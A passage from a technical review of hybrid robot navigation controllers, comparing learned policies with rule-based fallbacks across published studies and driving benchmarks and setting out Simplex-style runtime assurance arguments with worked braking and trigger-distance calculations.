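The gain is hard to attribute to the rules alone. Jin and colleagues trained the blended controllers with the potential field switched on, so the field may have helped the policies learn as well as correcting them in flight. Testing the same policies with the field switched off would have separated the two effects. The study also has no rules-only test. Such a test would need a pull towards the target, because a field that only repels the drone would not guide it there.

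The policies alone also performed very poorly among obstacles. A gain of 45 points is possible only when the policy alone fails in at least 45 per cent of runs. Even the best combination hit something or left the area in 26.4 per cent of runs.

### Following a person through clutter

When the policy is already fairly good, the gain can be much smaller. *Adaptive Reinforcement and Model Predictive Control Switching for Safe Human-Robot Cooperative Navigation* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes ARMS, a controller for a robot that accompanies a person at a target distance of about 1.1 metres. ARMS blends a PPO policy with a one-step form of MPC, which chooses commands that keep the robot near the person and clear of obstacles. A separate network sets the weights from a few inputs, including the clearance, the time to the next collision and whether the MPC has found a valid command.

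Liu and colleagues, unusually, give the rules more weight in open space, where predictable driving is easy, and the learned policy more weight in clutter. In a narrow passage, the rules' simplified constraints may exclude every command even though a safe movement exists. The policy then drives alone. This keeps the robot from freezing, but it loses the rules' protection where there is least room.

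In the most cluttered scene, with 300 trials, the success rates were:

| Controller | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| ARMS | 82.5 |
| Policy alone | 79.4 |
| DWA | 75.4 |
| MPC that plans ten steps ahead | 24.1 |

ARMS's success rate was 3.1 percentage points higher than that of the policy alone, or about nine more successes in 300 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two versions that switched completely between the policy and the rules, instead of blending them, succeeded in 72.1 and 78.3 per cent of trials. Both did worse than the policy alone, so adding rules can make a controller worse if they are combined badly with the policy.

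ARMS took 5.2 milliseconds to compute each step, a third less than the ten-step MPC. The robot updates its commands 20 times a second, so either would fit comfortably into the 50 milliseconds available.

CARE, a later controller by Liu and colleagues for the same task, uses a rule module only when the robot is stuck. A learned policy proposes a command and a safety filter corrects it. After eight steps in a row with too little movement, the rule module, DWA, proposes commands instead of the policy until the robot is moving properly again.

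This takeover was switched on and off in 300 matched simulated runs on new maps. When a hazard lay beside the person's route, every version completed every run. When the hazard lay on the route, so that the person could pass but the robot had to go round, the takeover raised success from 96.3 to 98.3 per cent, a gain of only six runs. The person's average waiting time fell more clearly, from 1.7 seconds to 0.4, mostly because a few very long waits disappeared.

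The full version of CARE, which also searches for better commands close to the proposed one, succeeded in 98.7 per cent of the runs with a blocked route. DWA with the same safety filter succeeded in 97.3 per cent, but took an average of 15.7 milliseconds per command, compared with 6.8 for CARE. A rule module that drives the robot only when needed can therefore use less computing time than one that drives it throughout.

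### A search where the planner did better alone

Dimša and colleagues found a less favourable result for the combination. Their simulated robot moved through a burning building one grid cell at a time and had 500 steps to find six people. It could observe only the cells within a three-cell range. They tested all the controllers on the same 250 layouts.

The learned policy used PPO and a network with memory. A shield checked each of its moves and rejected any that led too close to a known fire, a person or dangerous ground. It also checked the cells next to the destination, because the robot could slip sideways. A cautious MPC planner chose the replacement moves. Another version added a progress trigger, which gave the planner control for the rest of the run if the robot went 40 steps without observing a new cell.

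Dimša and colleagues also tested the cautious planner by itself, along with a plain MPC planner that did not allow for slipping.

| Controller | Found everyone (%) | Collisions per run | Computing time per decision (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 43 | 117.7 | 12 |
| Policy with shield | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Policy with shield and progress trigger | 40 | 0 | 53 |
| Cautious planner alone | 36 | 0 | 129 |
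| Plain planner alone | 94 | 0.2 | 274 |

The shield removed all collisions with walls and people but lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points. Adding the progress trigger recovered most of that loss, and the remaining difference from the policy alone could be due to chance. The planner supplied about 37 per cent of the moves with the shield alone and 65 per cent with the progress trigger added.

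The policy's 43 per cent success rate is not directly comparable with those in the drone studies, because a run could include many collisions and still count as a success. When the robot tried to enter a wall, the simulator blocked the move, counted a collision and let the run continue. If the first collision ended the run, as it does for the example robot, the policy's success rate would probably be far lower and the shield would look much better by comparison.

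Even so, the plain planner was by far the best controller. The shielded policy fell back on the cautious planner, which found everyone in only 36 per cent of runs when used alone. Dimša and colleagues did not test the plain planner as the fallback, so the low success rates do not rule out a better combination.

The combination's main advantage was that it computed commands faster. The example robot must choose a command every 100 milliseconds, which the combination can do because it takes 53 milliseconds. The plain planner takes 274 milliseconds, and a robot moving at full speed would travel 14 centimetres in that time. A faster computer or a slower robot would remove this problem and leave little reason to use the combination for this task.

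The plain planner's lead also depended on the layouts. These buildings had safe ground and corridors three cells wide. On another set of 500 layouts, with narrower passages and more dangerous ground, the plain planner collided at least once in 48 per cent of runs.

### Moving the trigger threshold

Many combinations have a setting that determines how readily the rules take over. Hatch and colleagues used an alarm threshold of 50 per cent and reported no others. A lower threshold catches more crashes but also stops the robot more often when nothing is wrong. Designers call this the performance-robustness trade-off, where performance means speed and completed runs in ordinary conditions, and robustness means avoiding failure in difficult ones.

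Suppose the example robot's policy would crash in 100 of 1,000 runs, each takeover adds 4 seconds, and one takeover in 100 ends in a crash. The table shows possible results for three thresholds.

| Alarm threshold | Crashes caught | False takeovers | Crashes missed | Crashes during takeovers | Total crash rate | Extra time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 3,000 | 1 | 31 | 3.2% | 12.4 s |
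| 50% | 95 | 500 | 5 | 6 | 1.1% | 2.4 s |
| 90% | 70 | 50 | 30 | 1 | 3.1% | 0.5 s |

The lowest and highest thresholds have almost the same crash rate, but the lowest adds 25 times as much time. The middle threshold is the safest because the fallback sometimes fails. With a perfect fallback, the crash rates would be 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0 per cent from the lowest threshold to the highest, so lowering the threshold would reduce crashes but take more time.

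With a poor fallback, a low threshold can cause more crashes than it prevents. If one takeover in 20 ended in a crash, the 10 per cent threshold would lead to crashes in 15.6 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent for the policy alone. The drone study's A* fallback had a similar weakness. About two thirds of the collisions in that version happened while the fallback was flying the drone.

Dimša and colleagues found that a safety margin involves the same kind of choice when they compared three MPC planners without a learned policy on their 500 layouts. One did not account for slipping, one always avoided every cell the robot might slip into, and one avoided those cells only where it estimated that the robot could slip.

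| Safety margin | Completed (%) | Completed without a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 50.2 |
| Always | 35.0 | 34.4 |
| Only where the robot might slip | 81.6 | 81.2 |

The planner without a margin is the best by the first measure but far behind the adaptive one by the second. On layouts that both planners in a comparison completed, the adaptive margin took 14 more steps than no margin and 13 fewer than the constant margin. The adaptive planner worked well because it applied caution selectively, so it depended on good measurements. In a separate test, the robot hit a wall or a person in 9 of 250 runs with the largest measurement error and in none with smaller errors.

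Extra safety rules can also lower the success rate by leaving the controller with no valid command. *OASIS* (2026) reports that a version of its controller with additional safety constraints succeeded less often in a dense scene than one without them. The constrained version's solver also failed more often to find an acceptable command, which may explain the difference.

The level of trust in the learned policy can change during a run. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) starts with a chosen level and multiplies it by a fixed factor at every step. With full trust at the start and a factor of 0.999, 89 per cent remains after 120 steps, so the controller behaves almost like the policy alone. With a factor of 0.95, almost none remains, and the fallback takes over more readily. In many of the tests, a combination earned more reward than either the policy or the fallback alone.

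To choose a threshold, an engineer can test the combination at several values on the same layouts and record the success rate, collision rate and time for each. The engineer can then rule out any threshold that is both slower and less safe than another, such as the 10 per cent threshold in the example. The choice among the rest depends on how much harm a crash does compared with a delay. Cutting crashes from 3.1 to 1.1 per cent might justify 2 extra seconds per run for a hospital robot that carries drugs past patients, but not for a toy. The final test should use new layouts, because the threshold that did best on the first set may have done so partly by luck.

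## Whether better training could make the rules unnecessary

A rule module takes time, raises false alarms and sometimes causes crashes itself. If training could remove the policy's rare failures, the robot would not need one.

### Training on the cases that fail

An engineer who knows which layout causes trouble can have the simulator present it more often. If a thin post blocks the route in one episode in 500, 10,000 ordinary training episodes contain about 20 posts. Putting a post in every fifth episode raises that to 2,000. Paul and colleagues improved their running robot in a similar way.

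A program can search for layouts that make a policy fail when nobody knows which ones do. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) fine-tunes a driving planner through self-play, with a learned model of the surroundings as its opponent. It also includes a test made up of rare but recoverable scenes, such as jaywalking pedestrians, accident sites and construction zones. Recoverable scenes are also the useful ones for training, because a policy cannot learn to avoid a crash that no command would prevent.

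### Training with a filter and driving without it

Rules can also be used only during training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a safety filter based on a control barrier function, then ran them without the filter.

During training, the policy also loses reward whenever the filter has to correct a command. The extra reward term is:

min(∇h · u + αh, 0) + exp(−|u − u_safe|² / σ²) − 1

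Here u is the policy's command, u_safe is the filtered one, and σ sets how large a correction counts as serious. The first part measures how badly the command violates the barrier condition. The rest measures how far the filter had to change the command, and it can never subtract more than 1 point.

In the earlier example, a drone flies at 1 metre per second towards a disc of radius 1 metre, with σ = 0.5. At 2.5 metres from the disc's centre, the command is safe and the term is zero. At 2 metres, the filter cuts the speed to 0.75 metres per second and the policy loses 1.2 points. At 1.1 metres, it loses about 3. The penalty therefore grows as the drone approaches, starting long before any collision, whereas a plain crash penalty applies only on contact.

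Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of training on a simulated robot in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and extra reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Extra reward only | – | 91.9 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Neither | – | 51.4 |

The policy trained with both the filter and the reward did far better than the ordinary policy when run without a filter. Most of that gain came from the reward, since training with the reward alone scored almost as well. The benefit of training with the filter was clearer under random disturbances, typically a fifth of the robot's top speed, where the success rate was 91.7 per cent with both parts and 87.6 per cent with the reward alone.

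The policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it. With the filter removed, it did worse than a policy that had never had one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found similar dependence in the policies they tested on their drone.

Removing the filter raised even the best policy's failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent, so an engineer who can run the filter on the robot should keep it. Yang and colleagues removed it from their physical robot, a humanoid, because noisy estimates of the robot's state make a filter hard to run. The humanoid still walked around obstacles when its velocity command would have taken it into them. It also climbed steps 0.3 metres high, which a policy trained without the barrier terms could not do. Yang and colleagues gave no success rates for these demonstrations, so they do not show how often the robot would fail.

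*HULK* (2026) uses the same approach for humanoids that handle objects with force, and states that the unfiltered policy does not have the filter's theoretical guarantee. An engineer must also still write the barrier function, and if it leaves out glass doors, training will not teach the policy to avoid them.

### Learned policies against classical planners

In several recent tests, learned policies beat hand-written planners. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Collision-Free Locomotion of an Underactuated Biped* describes a simulated two-legged robot with one learned network for walking and another for navigation. For comparison, the researchers kept the walking network but replaced the navigation network with classical planners, including RRT*, which grows a tree of random paths across the map until a branch reaches the target. They tested each controller in 100 trials with fixed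 obstacles and 100 with moving ones.

| What steers the robot | Fixed: success (%) | Fixed: collisions (%) | Moving: success (%) | Moving: collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned network | 98 | 2 | 88 | 12 |
| A* | 76 | 2 | 68 | 20 |
| RRT* | 78 | 22 | 68 | 32 |
| Potential field | 63 | 37 | 55 | 45 |

Among fixed obstacles, A* collided no more often than the learned network. It did worse overall because 22 per cent of its runs ended in falls or timeouts, probably because the pure-pursuit tracker that followed its path commanded turns the robot could not make. The walking network had also trained with the learned network and adapted to its commands, so it may have followed the planners' commands less well. A tracker that limited turns to those the robot could make might have removed much of the difference.

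The learned network also relied on classical planning. A planner computed a route on a known map before each run, and the network steered towards a point a short way along that route. The result therefore supports learning the local steering, but not dropping the global planner. All the results come from one training run in simulation.

A test on a wheeled robot produced an even larger gap. In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) mainly study how to detect when a robot has strayed from its instructions. To return the robot to its route, they trained a PPO policy to avoid obstacles and compared it with four local planners in 2,048 simulated runs. TEB (timed elastic band) bends a whole path away from obstacles like a rubber band. MPPI is the random-sampling form of MPC that Johnson and colleagues used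 for their off-road vehicle.

| Controller | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Stalls and timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 87.3 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Potential field | 57.4 | 7.8 | 34.5 |
| TEB | 55.4 | 37.5 | 6.9 |
| DWA | 24.1 | 73.1 | 0.7 |
| MPPI | 3.4 | 86.1 | 0.4 |

Jeong and colleagues do not report tuning the planners, and some of the scores suggest poor settings. MPPI failed in more than 96 per cent of runs even when the target was only 5 metres away, although the obstacles stood at least 2 metres apart and the robot was about 1 metre across. DWA reached 75.4 per cent in the most cluttered ARMS scene, so its score of 24.1 per cent here reflects the set-up as much as the method. The figures are also inconsistent. The potential field's results for each target distance average 47.4 per cent, 10 points below its headline score, while the learned policy's average matches its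 headline score. The learned policy leads by a wide margin on either set of figures.

The potential field had slightly fewer collisions than the policy but did worse overall because it got stuck. The simulator ended any run in which the robot moved less than 0.2 metres in 3 seconds, which left little time to recover. A progress trigger with a wall-following rule might have freed the robot in many of those runs, but Jeong and colleagues did not test that combination. Their test terrain also contained the same cylinders and wall-shaped boxes as the training terrain. It had no dead ends because the obstacles were 2 metres apart, so the test provides little evidence about the layouts that usually justify a rule module.

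### A rule that did not know about the person

*Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo, Moniz and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned policy with a rule-based controller on a physical four-legged robot that leads a blind or partially sighted person by a handle. The policy, trained with PPO, receives an overhead picture of the surroundings that includes the person's position. The rule-based controller projects five curves onto the floor in front of the robot and follows the one that stays longest on walkable ground.

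Each controller made three runs around a rubbish bin and a planter. The rule-based controller led the person into the bin every time. The policy kept the person clear of the bin, but the robot touched the planter in two runs. On a curved wooden bridge, the rule-based controller led the person into the edge in all three runs. The policy kept the person clear of the edge, but the robot had two collisions at higher speeds.

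The rule-based controller had no information about the person's position. It also chose the turn to the right when several looked equally good, and on the bridge the person was walking on the robot's right. An engineer could widen the strip that each curve has to keep clear so that it covers both the robot and the person. Until someone tests that version, the result is stronger evidence for the value of knowing the person's position than for the value of learning.

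A hand-written safety filter checked the commands of both controllers, so the better one in this test was itself a hybrid. The filter slowed the robot in front of obstacles and pushed it sideways when one came too close. Golemo and colleagues explain that the policy may steer the robot close to an obstacle to leave more room for the person. The filter did not prevent every contact.

### Road-driving benchmarks

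Learned and rule-based planners are both better developed for road driving, because many research groups test on the same scenes. nuPlan is a benchmark built from recorded drives. A planner controls one simulated car and gets a score from 0 to 100 that covers collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort. A serious violation, such as causing a collision, can reduce a scene's score to zero. In the "reactive" version, the other cars respond to the planner's car. interPlan makes nuPlan scenes harder, for example by adding crashed cars or a pedestrian who steps into the road.

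*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for learned, rule-based and combined planners. The nuPlan column covers 1,118 reactive scenes, and the interPlan column covers 80.

| Planner | Type | nuPlan | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54.2 | 25.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | 93.8 | – |
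| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Combined | 92.1 | 41.6 |
| FlowDrive* | Combined | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Combined | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW is the best evidence here for relying on training. It was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator where many copies of the policy drove among each other. Although its training used no nuPlan data, it beat the rule-based PDM-Closed on nuPlan by 1.7 points. On interPlan, the test that matters most for rare cases, PDM-Closed beat all the learned planners with a listed score, but GIGAFLOW has no score listed there.

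PDM-Closed may also have an advantage in these tests because it extends the same standard car-following formula that controls the other cars in reactive nuPlan scenes. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced those cars with more realistic traffic and found that rule-based planners no longer had this advantage. Learned planners are still improving. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports that its new training method helped most on reactive and difficult scenes.

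Mosaic combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive*, a version of FlowDrive that already includes some hand-written rules for selecting paths. At each step, each planner proposes a path. A shared rule rejects any path predicted to cause a collision within 2 seconds, and a formula picks the better remaining path. If both paths fail the check, the car brakes hard.

The combination caused 40 collisions in the 1,118 nuPlan scenes with the check switched off and 16 with it on. Either planner alone with the same check caused about as many as the 16, with 17 for PDM-Closed and 15 for FlowDrive*, so the check, not the second planner, prevented the collisions. Le Large and colleagues judged that ten of the 16 were unavoidable faults of the benchmark, such as a car that starts the scene already in a collision. The second planner did help reduce the number of scenes with a score of zero, which fell to 17, compared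 with 28 for PDM-Closed and 23 for FlowDrive*.

How well each planner did on interPlan depended on the kind of scene. Each kind had only ten scenes, so small differences mean little.

| interPlan scenes | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive* | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 61.7 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 53.6 | 78.4 | 86.2 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 9.2 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| Crashed cars | 0 | 0 | 29.8 |
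| Construction zone | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.9 |

Both planners scored zero in scenes with crashed cars, but the combination scored 29.8, perhaps because it could switch between them partway through a scene. It gained nothing in construction zones, because both planners proposed bad plans and it could only choose between them.

A rule can fail in situations its designer did not plan for, as PDM-Closed does. It considers 15 paths, made from five speeds and three positions: the centre of the lane, 1 metre to the left and 1 metre to the right. If a car blocks most of the lane, none of these positions leaves room to pass, so the planner can only stop behind it. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a rule-based planner that can also change lanes and relax some traffic rules when necessary. This planner nearly doubled the best earlier rule-based score on interPlan. Combined with a learned planner that uses a language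 model, it scored 74, which is 20 points above Mosaic if both used the same set of scenes. Rules therefore improved quickly once their designers could see from a public test what was missing.

### What driving companies say they do

Two companies that work on driverless cars describe independent checks that run alongside their learned driving models. Both companies have a commercial interest in these accounts.

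Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the company has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models. A separate onboard system checks every path these models propose against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) had already described such a layer. The limits it enforces are fixed, but part of the checking is learned. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning.

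In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said the company had tried pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, but that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems. It also points out that Waymo's recommended standards favour a company with a long head start, and that advances in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

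NVIDIA, which sells computers and software to carmakers, relies more plainly on fixed rules. In a 2026 blog post, it describes a layer of "deterministic, rule-based functions", including automatic emergency braking, around AI driving models. One reason it gives is that regulators want proof that a car stays within set bounds as well as evidence that it drives well. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* likewise describes pairing the company's Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks.

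Neither company reported in its 2026 post how often the checks intervene or how many collisions they prevent. The posts therefore show that experienced developers consider such checks worth having, but not how much the checks improve a car's safety.

### Can the remaining failures be listed in advance?

The two sides disagree mainly about whether engineers can list the failures that remain after ordinary training. A rule module can cover the failures they list, but it will miss the ones they don't foresee, and broader training may handle those better.

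Suppose the example robot's policy fails in 40 of 1,000 runs, and a rule module would prevent 90 per cent of the failures on the engineer's list and none of the others. Retraining on a wide range of generated layouts would prevent 80 per cent of the listed failures and, because the policy generalises, 30 per cent of the others.

| Failures on the list | Failures not on the list | Left with rules | Left with retraining | Left with both |
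|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 30 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 21.2 |

With these figures, rules prevent more failures than retraining when the list covers more than three quarters of the failures, and fewer when it covers less. Using both is best in every row, provided the rules work as well on the retrained policy and cause no failures of their own. But when most failures are missing from the list, adding rules to retraining prevents fewer than two additional failures, and the rules' false alarms could easily cancel that gain.

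The geometric failures of a robot on a flat floor are unusually easy to list before the robot has driven. An obstacle straight ahead, a dead end and a target inside the safety margin all follow from the shape of the room and the way the controller works. Failures on a city street are much harder to list, because police officers direct traffic by hand and people leave unfamiliar objects in the road. Waymo says it is impossible to find every such case on the road.

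Designers can write some rules by listing only the bad outcomes, without listing what might cause them. Mosaic's check predicts a collision whether the other object is a car or a fallen tree, and a progress trigger reacts to a stuck robot whatever the reason. Such rules cover many unforeseen situations, as long as the sensors detect the obstacle and the prediction is roughly right. But detecting a bad outcome is easier than working out what to do instead. Braking keeps the car from hitting the barriers of a construction zone, but the car still has to find a way through.

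Training has a similar limit, because a simulator can generate only what its builders have modelled. It can combine posts, walls and people in ways no engineer would think of, an advantage over a written list. But if lidar beams never pass through glass in the simulator, no number of generated layouts will teach the policy about glass doors. Waymo similarly says that driving without a human on board reveals situations that simulations might smooth over.

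For the example robot, the engineer can retrain the policy on the listed layouts and then test it with the rule module on and off. If the module no longer prevents failures, the engineer can remove its triggers for those layouts. Keeping a general collision check has little downside, since it acts only when it predicts a collision, and it may still prevent a failure that neither the training nor the list included.

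## What can be proved about the fallback and the switch

A general collision check may catch failures that nobody listed in advance, but no number of tests can show that it will catch all of them. In some designs, engineers can instead prove that the switch and the fallback keep the robot safe whatever the learned policy commands, without verifying the policy itself.

### The Simplex architecture

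Engineers first developed the idea to safely upgrade control and radar systems while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a similar need in factories that kept outdated software because one faulty upgrade could stop production. Its Simplex architecture runs the new software alongside a simple, trusted controller that takes over if the new software malfunctions. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members inserted bugs into its control software, and the bugs did not make the control any worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same design to a machine that deposits thin films on semiconductors.

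*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. An engineer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. The computer runs the fast program, which may reorder the list but not change its items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the final output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

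A driving command is harder to check than a sorted list, because its effect depends on what the robot does next. A Simplex switch therefore accepts a command if the fallback could still save the robot afterwards. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a backup that uses simpler control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the backup can handle.

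*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the broader term "runtime assurance" for any mechanism that replaces or modifies an unverified controller's commands during operation, which includes both Simplex switches and safety filters. The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

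Because the proof does not depend on the learned policy, an engineer can retrain the policy without repeating the proof.

### The aircraft standard

ASTM, a technical standards organisation, adopted a practice for runtime assurance in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM lists the 2021 version as active. The practice is intended for uncrewed aircraft, but much of it also applies to ground robots.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes four trusted components around the unverified one. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor determines when to intervene, a switch selects which component's commands the aircraft follows, and one or more recovery functions serve as the fallback. The designer sets bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them, so that the fallback has room to keep the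 aircraft within the bounds.

The designer also has to work out the conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and the fallback can correct it, and must keep the robot within them. For example, if a robot's monitor works at up to 2.6 metres per second and its brakes are reliable only on dry floors, the robot must stay on dry floors and go no faster than 2.6 metres per second. ASTM also warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller.

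### The safety argument

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the robot safe. It is smaller than the set of collision-free states. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash.

The argument has four premises:

1. The monitor's estimate of the robot's state is accurate to within a known error.
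2. The fallback keeps the robot safe from every state in the recoverable set.
3. The switch acts before the robot leaves that set.
4. No single fault both makes the policy dangerous and disables the monitor, the switch or the fallback.

Suppose the robot is in the recoverable set when the monitor checks it. If the policy's command would keep it there until the next check, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise the fallback takes over while it can still keep the robot safe. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so a robot that starts in the recoverable set never collides.

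This reasoning does not depend on the quality of the policy. A policy that issued random commands would be as safe as a well-trained one, although the fallback would be in control most of the time.

### How early the switch must act

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Up to 0.2 seconds pass between when it reaches the trigger distance and when the brakes act, including the wait for the next sensor reading. In that time it travels up to 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres. It then needs 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 metres to stop, for a total of 1.425 metres. If the lidar can overstate a distance by 5 centimetres, the trigger distance has to be at least 1.475 metres.

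For speed v, delay τ, braking a and sensor error ε, the formula is:

trigger distance = v · τ + v² / 2a + ε

| Speed (m/s) | Travel during the delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | Trigger distance with 5 cm error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1.5 | 0.300 | 1.125 | 1.475 |
| 2.0 | 0.400 | 2.000 | 2.450 |
| 3.0 | 0.600 | 4.500 | 5.150 |

Doubling the speed doubles the distance travelled during the delay but quadruples the braking distance. At 3 metres per second, the trigger distance is longer than the lidar's 4-metre range, so the robot cannot detect the wall in time. It can do so only at speeds up to about 2.6 metres per second.

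The table assumes a constant speed during the delay, but the policy might accelerate. If the robot is moving at 1 metre per second and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, it reaches 1.2 metres per second before the brakes act. It then needs a trigger distance of 0.99 metres instead of 0.75. A proof that holds for every command has to use the larger figure, unless the robot is already at its top speed.

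The braking rate used must also be the lowest the robot will encounter. If a heavy load reduces braking from 1 to 0.8 metres per second squared, stopping from 1.5 metres per second requires another 28 centimetres.

### A glass wall

A glass wall violates the assumption that the monitor's estimate is accurate. Suppose the wall is 1 metre ahead, but the lidar beams pass through it and the nearest reading is 4 metres. The error is then 3 metres instead of 5 centimetres, so the switch does not act and the robot hits the wall.

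Checking the data for impossible values would not help. An input manager of the kind ASTM describes can reject a compass reading of 400 degrees, but 4 metres is a normal lidar reading.

The proof by Zhong and colleagues has the same limit. Every command their robot carries out has passed the rule-based check, however badly the learned networks perform, but the check may use a wrong distance.

Some monitors use a statistical error limit instead of a fixed one. Conformal prediction, for instance, uses errors in past data to set a margin that covers a chosen share of future errors, such as 95 per cent. The survey *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) points out that this coverage holds only if the data in operation follow the same distribution as the past data. Even then, the 95 per cent is an average over all situations. If glass walls make up 1 per cent of them, the margin could fail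 at every glass wall and still cover 95 per cent of errors overall.

### A moving person

Braking that prevents a collision with a wall may not prevent one with a moving person. Suppose the robot and a person approach each other, each at 1.5 metres per second. The robot takes 1.7 seconds to stop, including the delay, and the person covers 2.55 metres in that time. The trigger distance therefore rises from 1.475 to 4.025 metres, just beyond the range of the lidar. Limiting the robot to 1.4 metres per second reduces it to 3.71 metres, which is within range.

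A person could still walk into the robot after it stops, so with braking as the only fallback, the engineer can prove only that the robot will be standing still if contact occurs. The proof must also assume a limit on how fast people move, because if someone runs at 3 metres per second, the robot may still be moving when they meet.

People can also appear from behind a corner, well inside the trigger distance, so the monitor has to assume that someone could step out of any hidden area at any moment.

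### A late message

The switch must act before the robot leaves the recoverable set, and one late message can prevent that. Suppose the command to brake usually arrives within the 0.2 seconds allowed but once takes 0.5 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 0.75 metres before it starts to brake. If the switch triggers 1.475 metres from the wall, 0.725 metres remain for braking, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second.

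The calculation therefore has to use the longest possible delay, which may be far above the average. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) measured the computing time of a Simplex system for a vehicle that follows a path. The average was 0.028 milliseconds and the longest was 4.13, nearly 150 times as long. Even the longest was well below the 50 milliseconds available for each control step. But a longer delay could still occur, so the measured maximum is not a proven limit.

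A timer in the motor controller can apply the brakes whenever no fresh approval arrives from the monitor within, say, 0.1 seconds, so that a lost message stops the robot instead of leaving it at full speed. The computer can also give the monitor and the fallback priority over the learned policy, as Sha and colleagues suggest, so that a policy stuck in a long calculation cannot delay them.

### One lidar for both parts

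If the policy and the monitor use the same lidar, one fault can affect both. Suppose the lidar's software freezes and keeps sending the last scan, which shows an empty corridor. The policy drives at full speed even if the corridor is no longer empty, and the monitor does not intervene because it receives the same scan.

A fault shared by the policy and the monitor can matter more than all the others together. If the policy makes a dangerous mistake in one run in 1,000 and the monitor independently fails in one run in 1,000, both happen in about one run in a million. If the lidar they share also freezes in one run in 10,000 and each freeze causes a crash, crashes become about 100 times more frequent.

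Checking each scan's time stamp would catch this fault. A separate sonar for the monitor would protect against more kinds of lidar failure, including the glass wall case. ASTM allows a system to use several monitors with different methods and inputs.

The policy and the fallback can also share a software fault. If they run in the same program, a bug in the policy's code could overwrite the fallback's memory. Sha therefore requires proof that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the trusted software.

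### Computing the recoverable set

Yang, Islam and colleagues explain in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* that the recoverable set determines when the switch has to act. For a robot that brakes in a straight line, engineers can find this set from the trigger distance formula alone. For more complicated movements, they use reachability analysis, which computes all the states the robot could reach under the fallback.

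Suppose the brakes are already on, and their strength is somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second squared. The analysis has three steps:

1. Choose a group of starting states, such as every distance from 1.6 to 1.7 metres from a wall combined with every speed from 1.4 to 1.5 metres per second.
2. Compute the range of states a short time later. After 0.1 seconds, the distance is between 1.45 and 1.57 metres and the speed is between 1.29 and 1.41 metres per second.
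3. Repeat until the robot has stopped. If none of the ranges includes a collision, all the starting states are recoverable.

In this case, even the fastest start with the weakest braking leaves the robot 0.35 metres from the wall, so the whole group belongs to the recoverable set.

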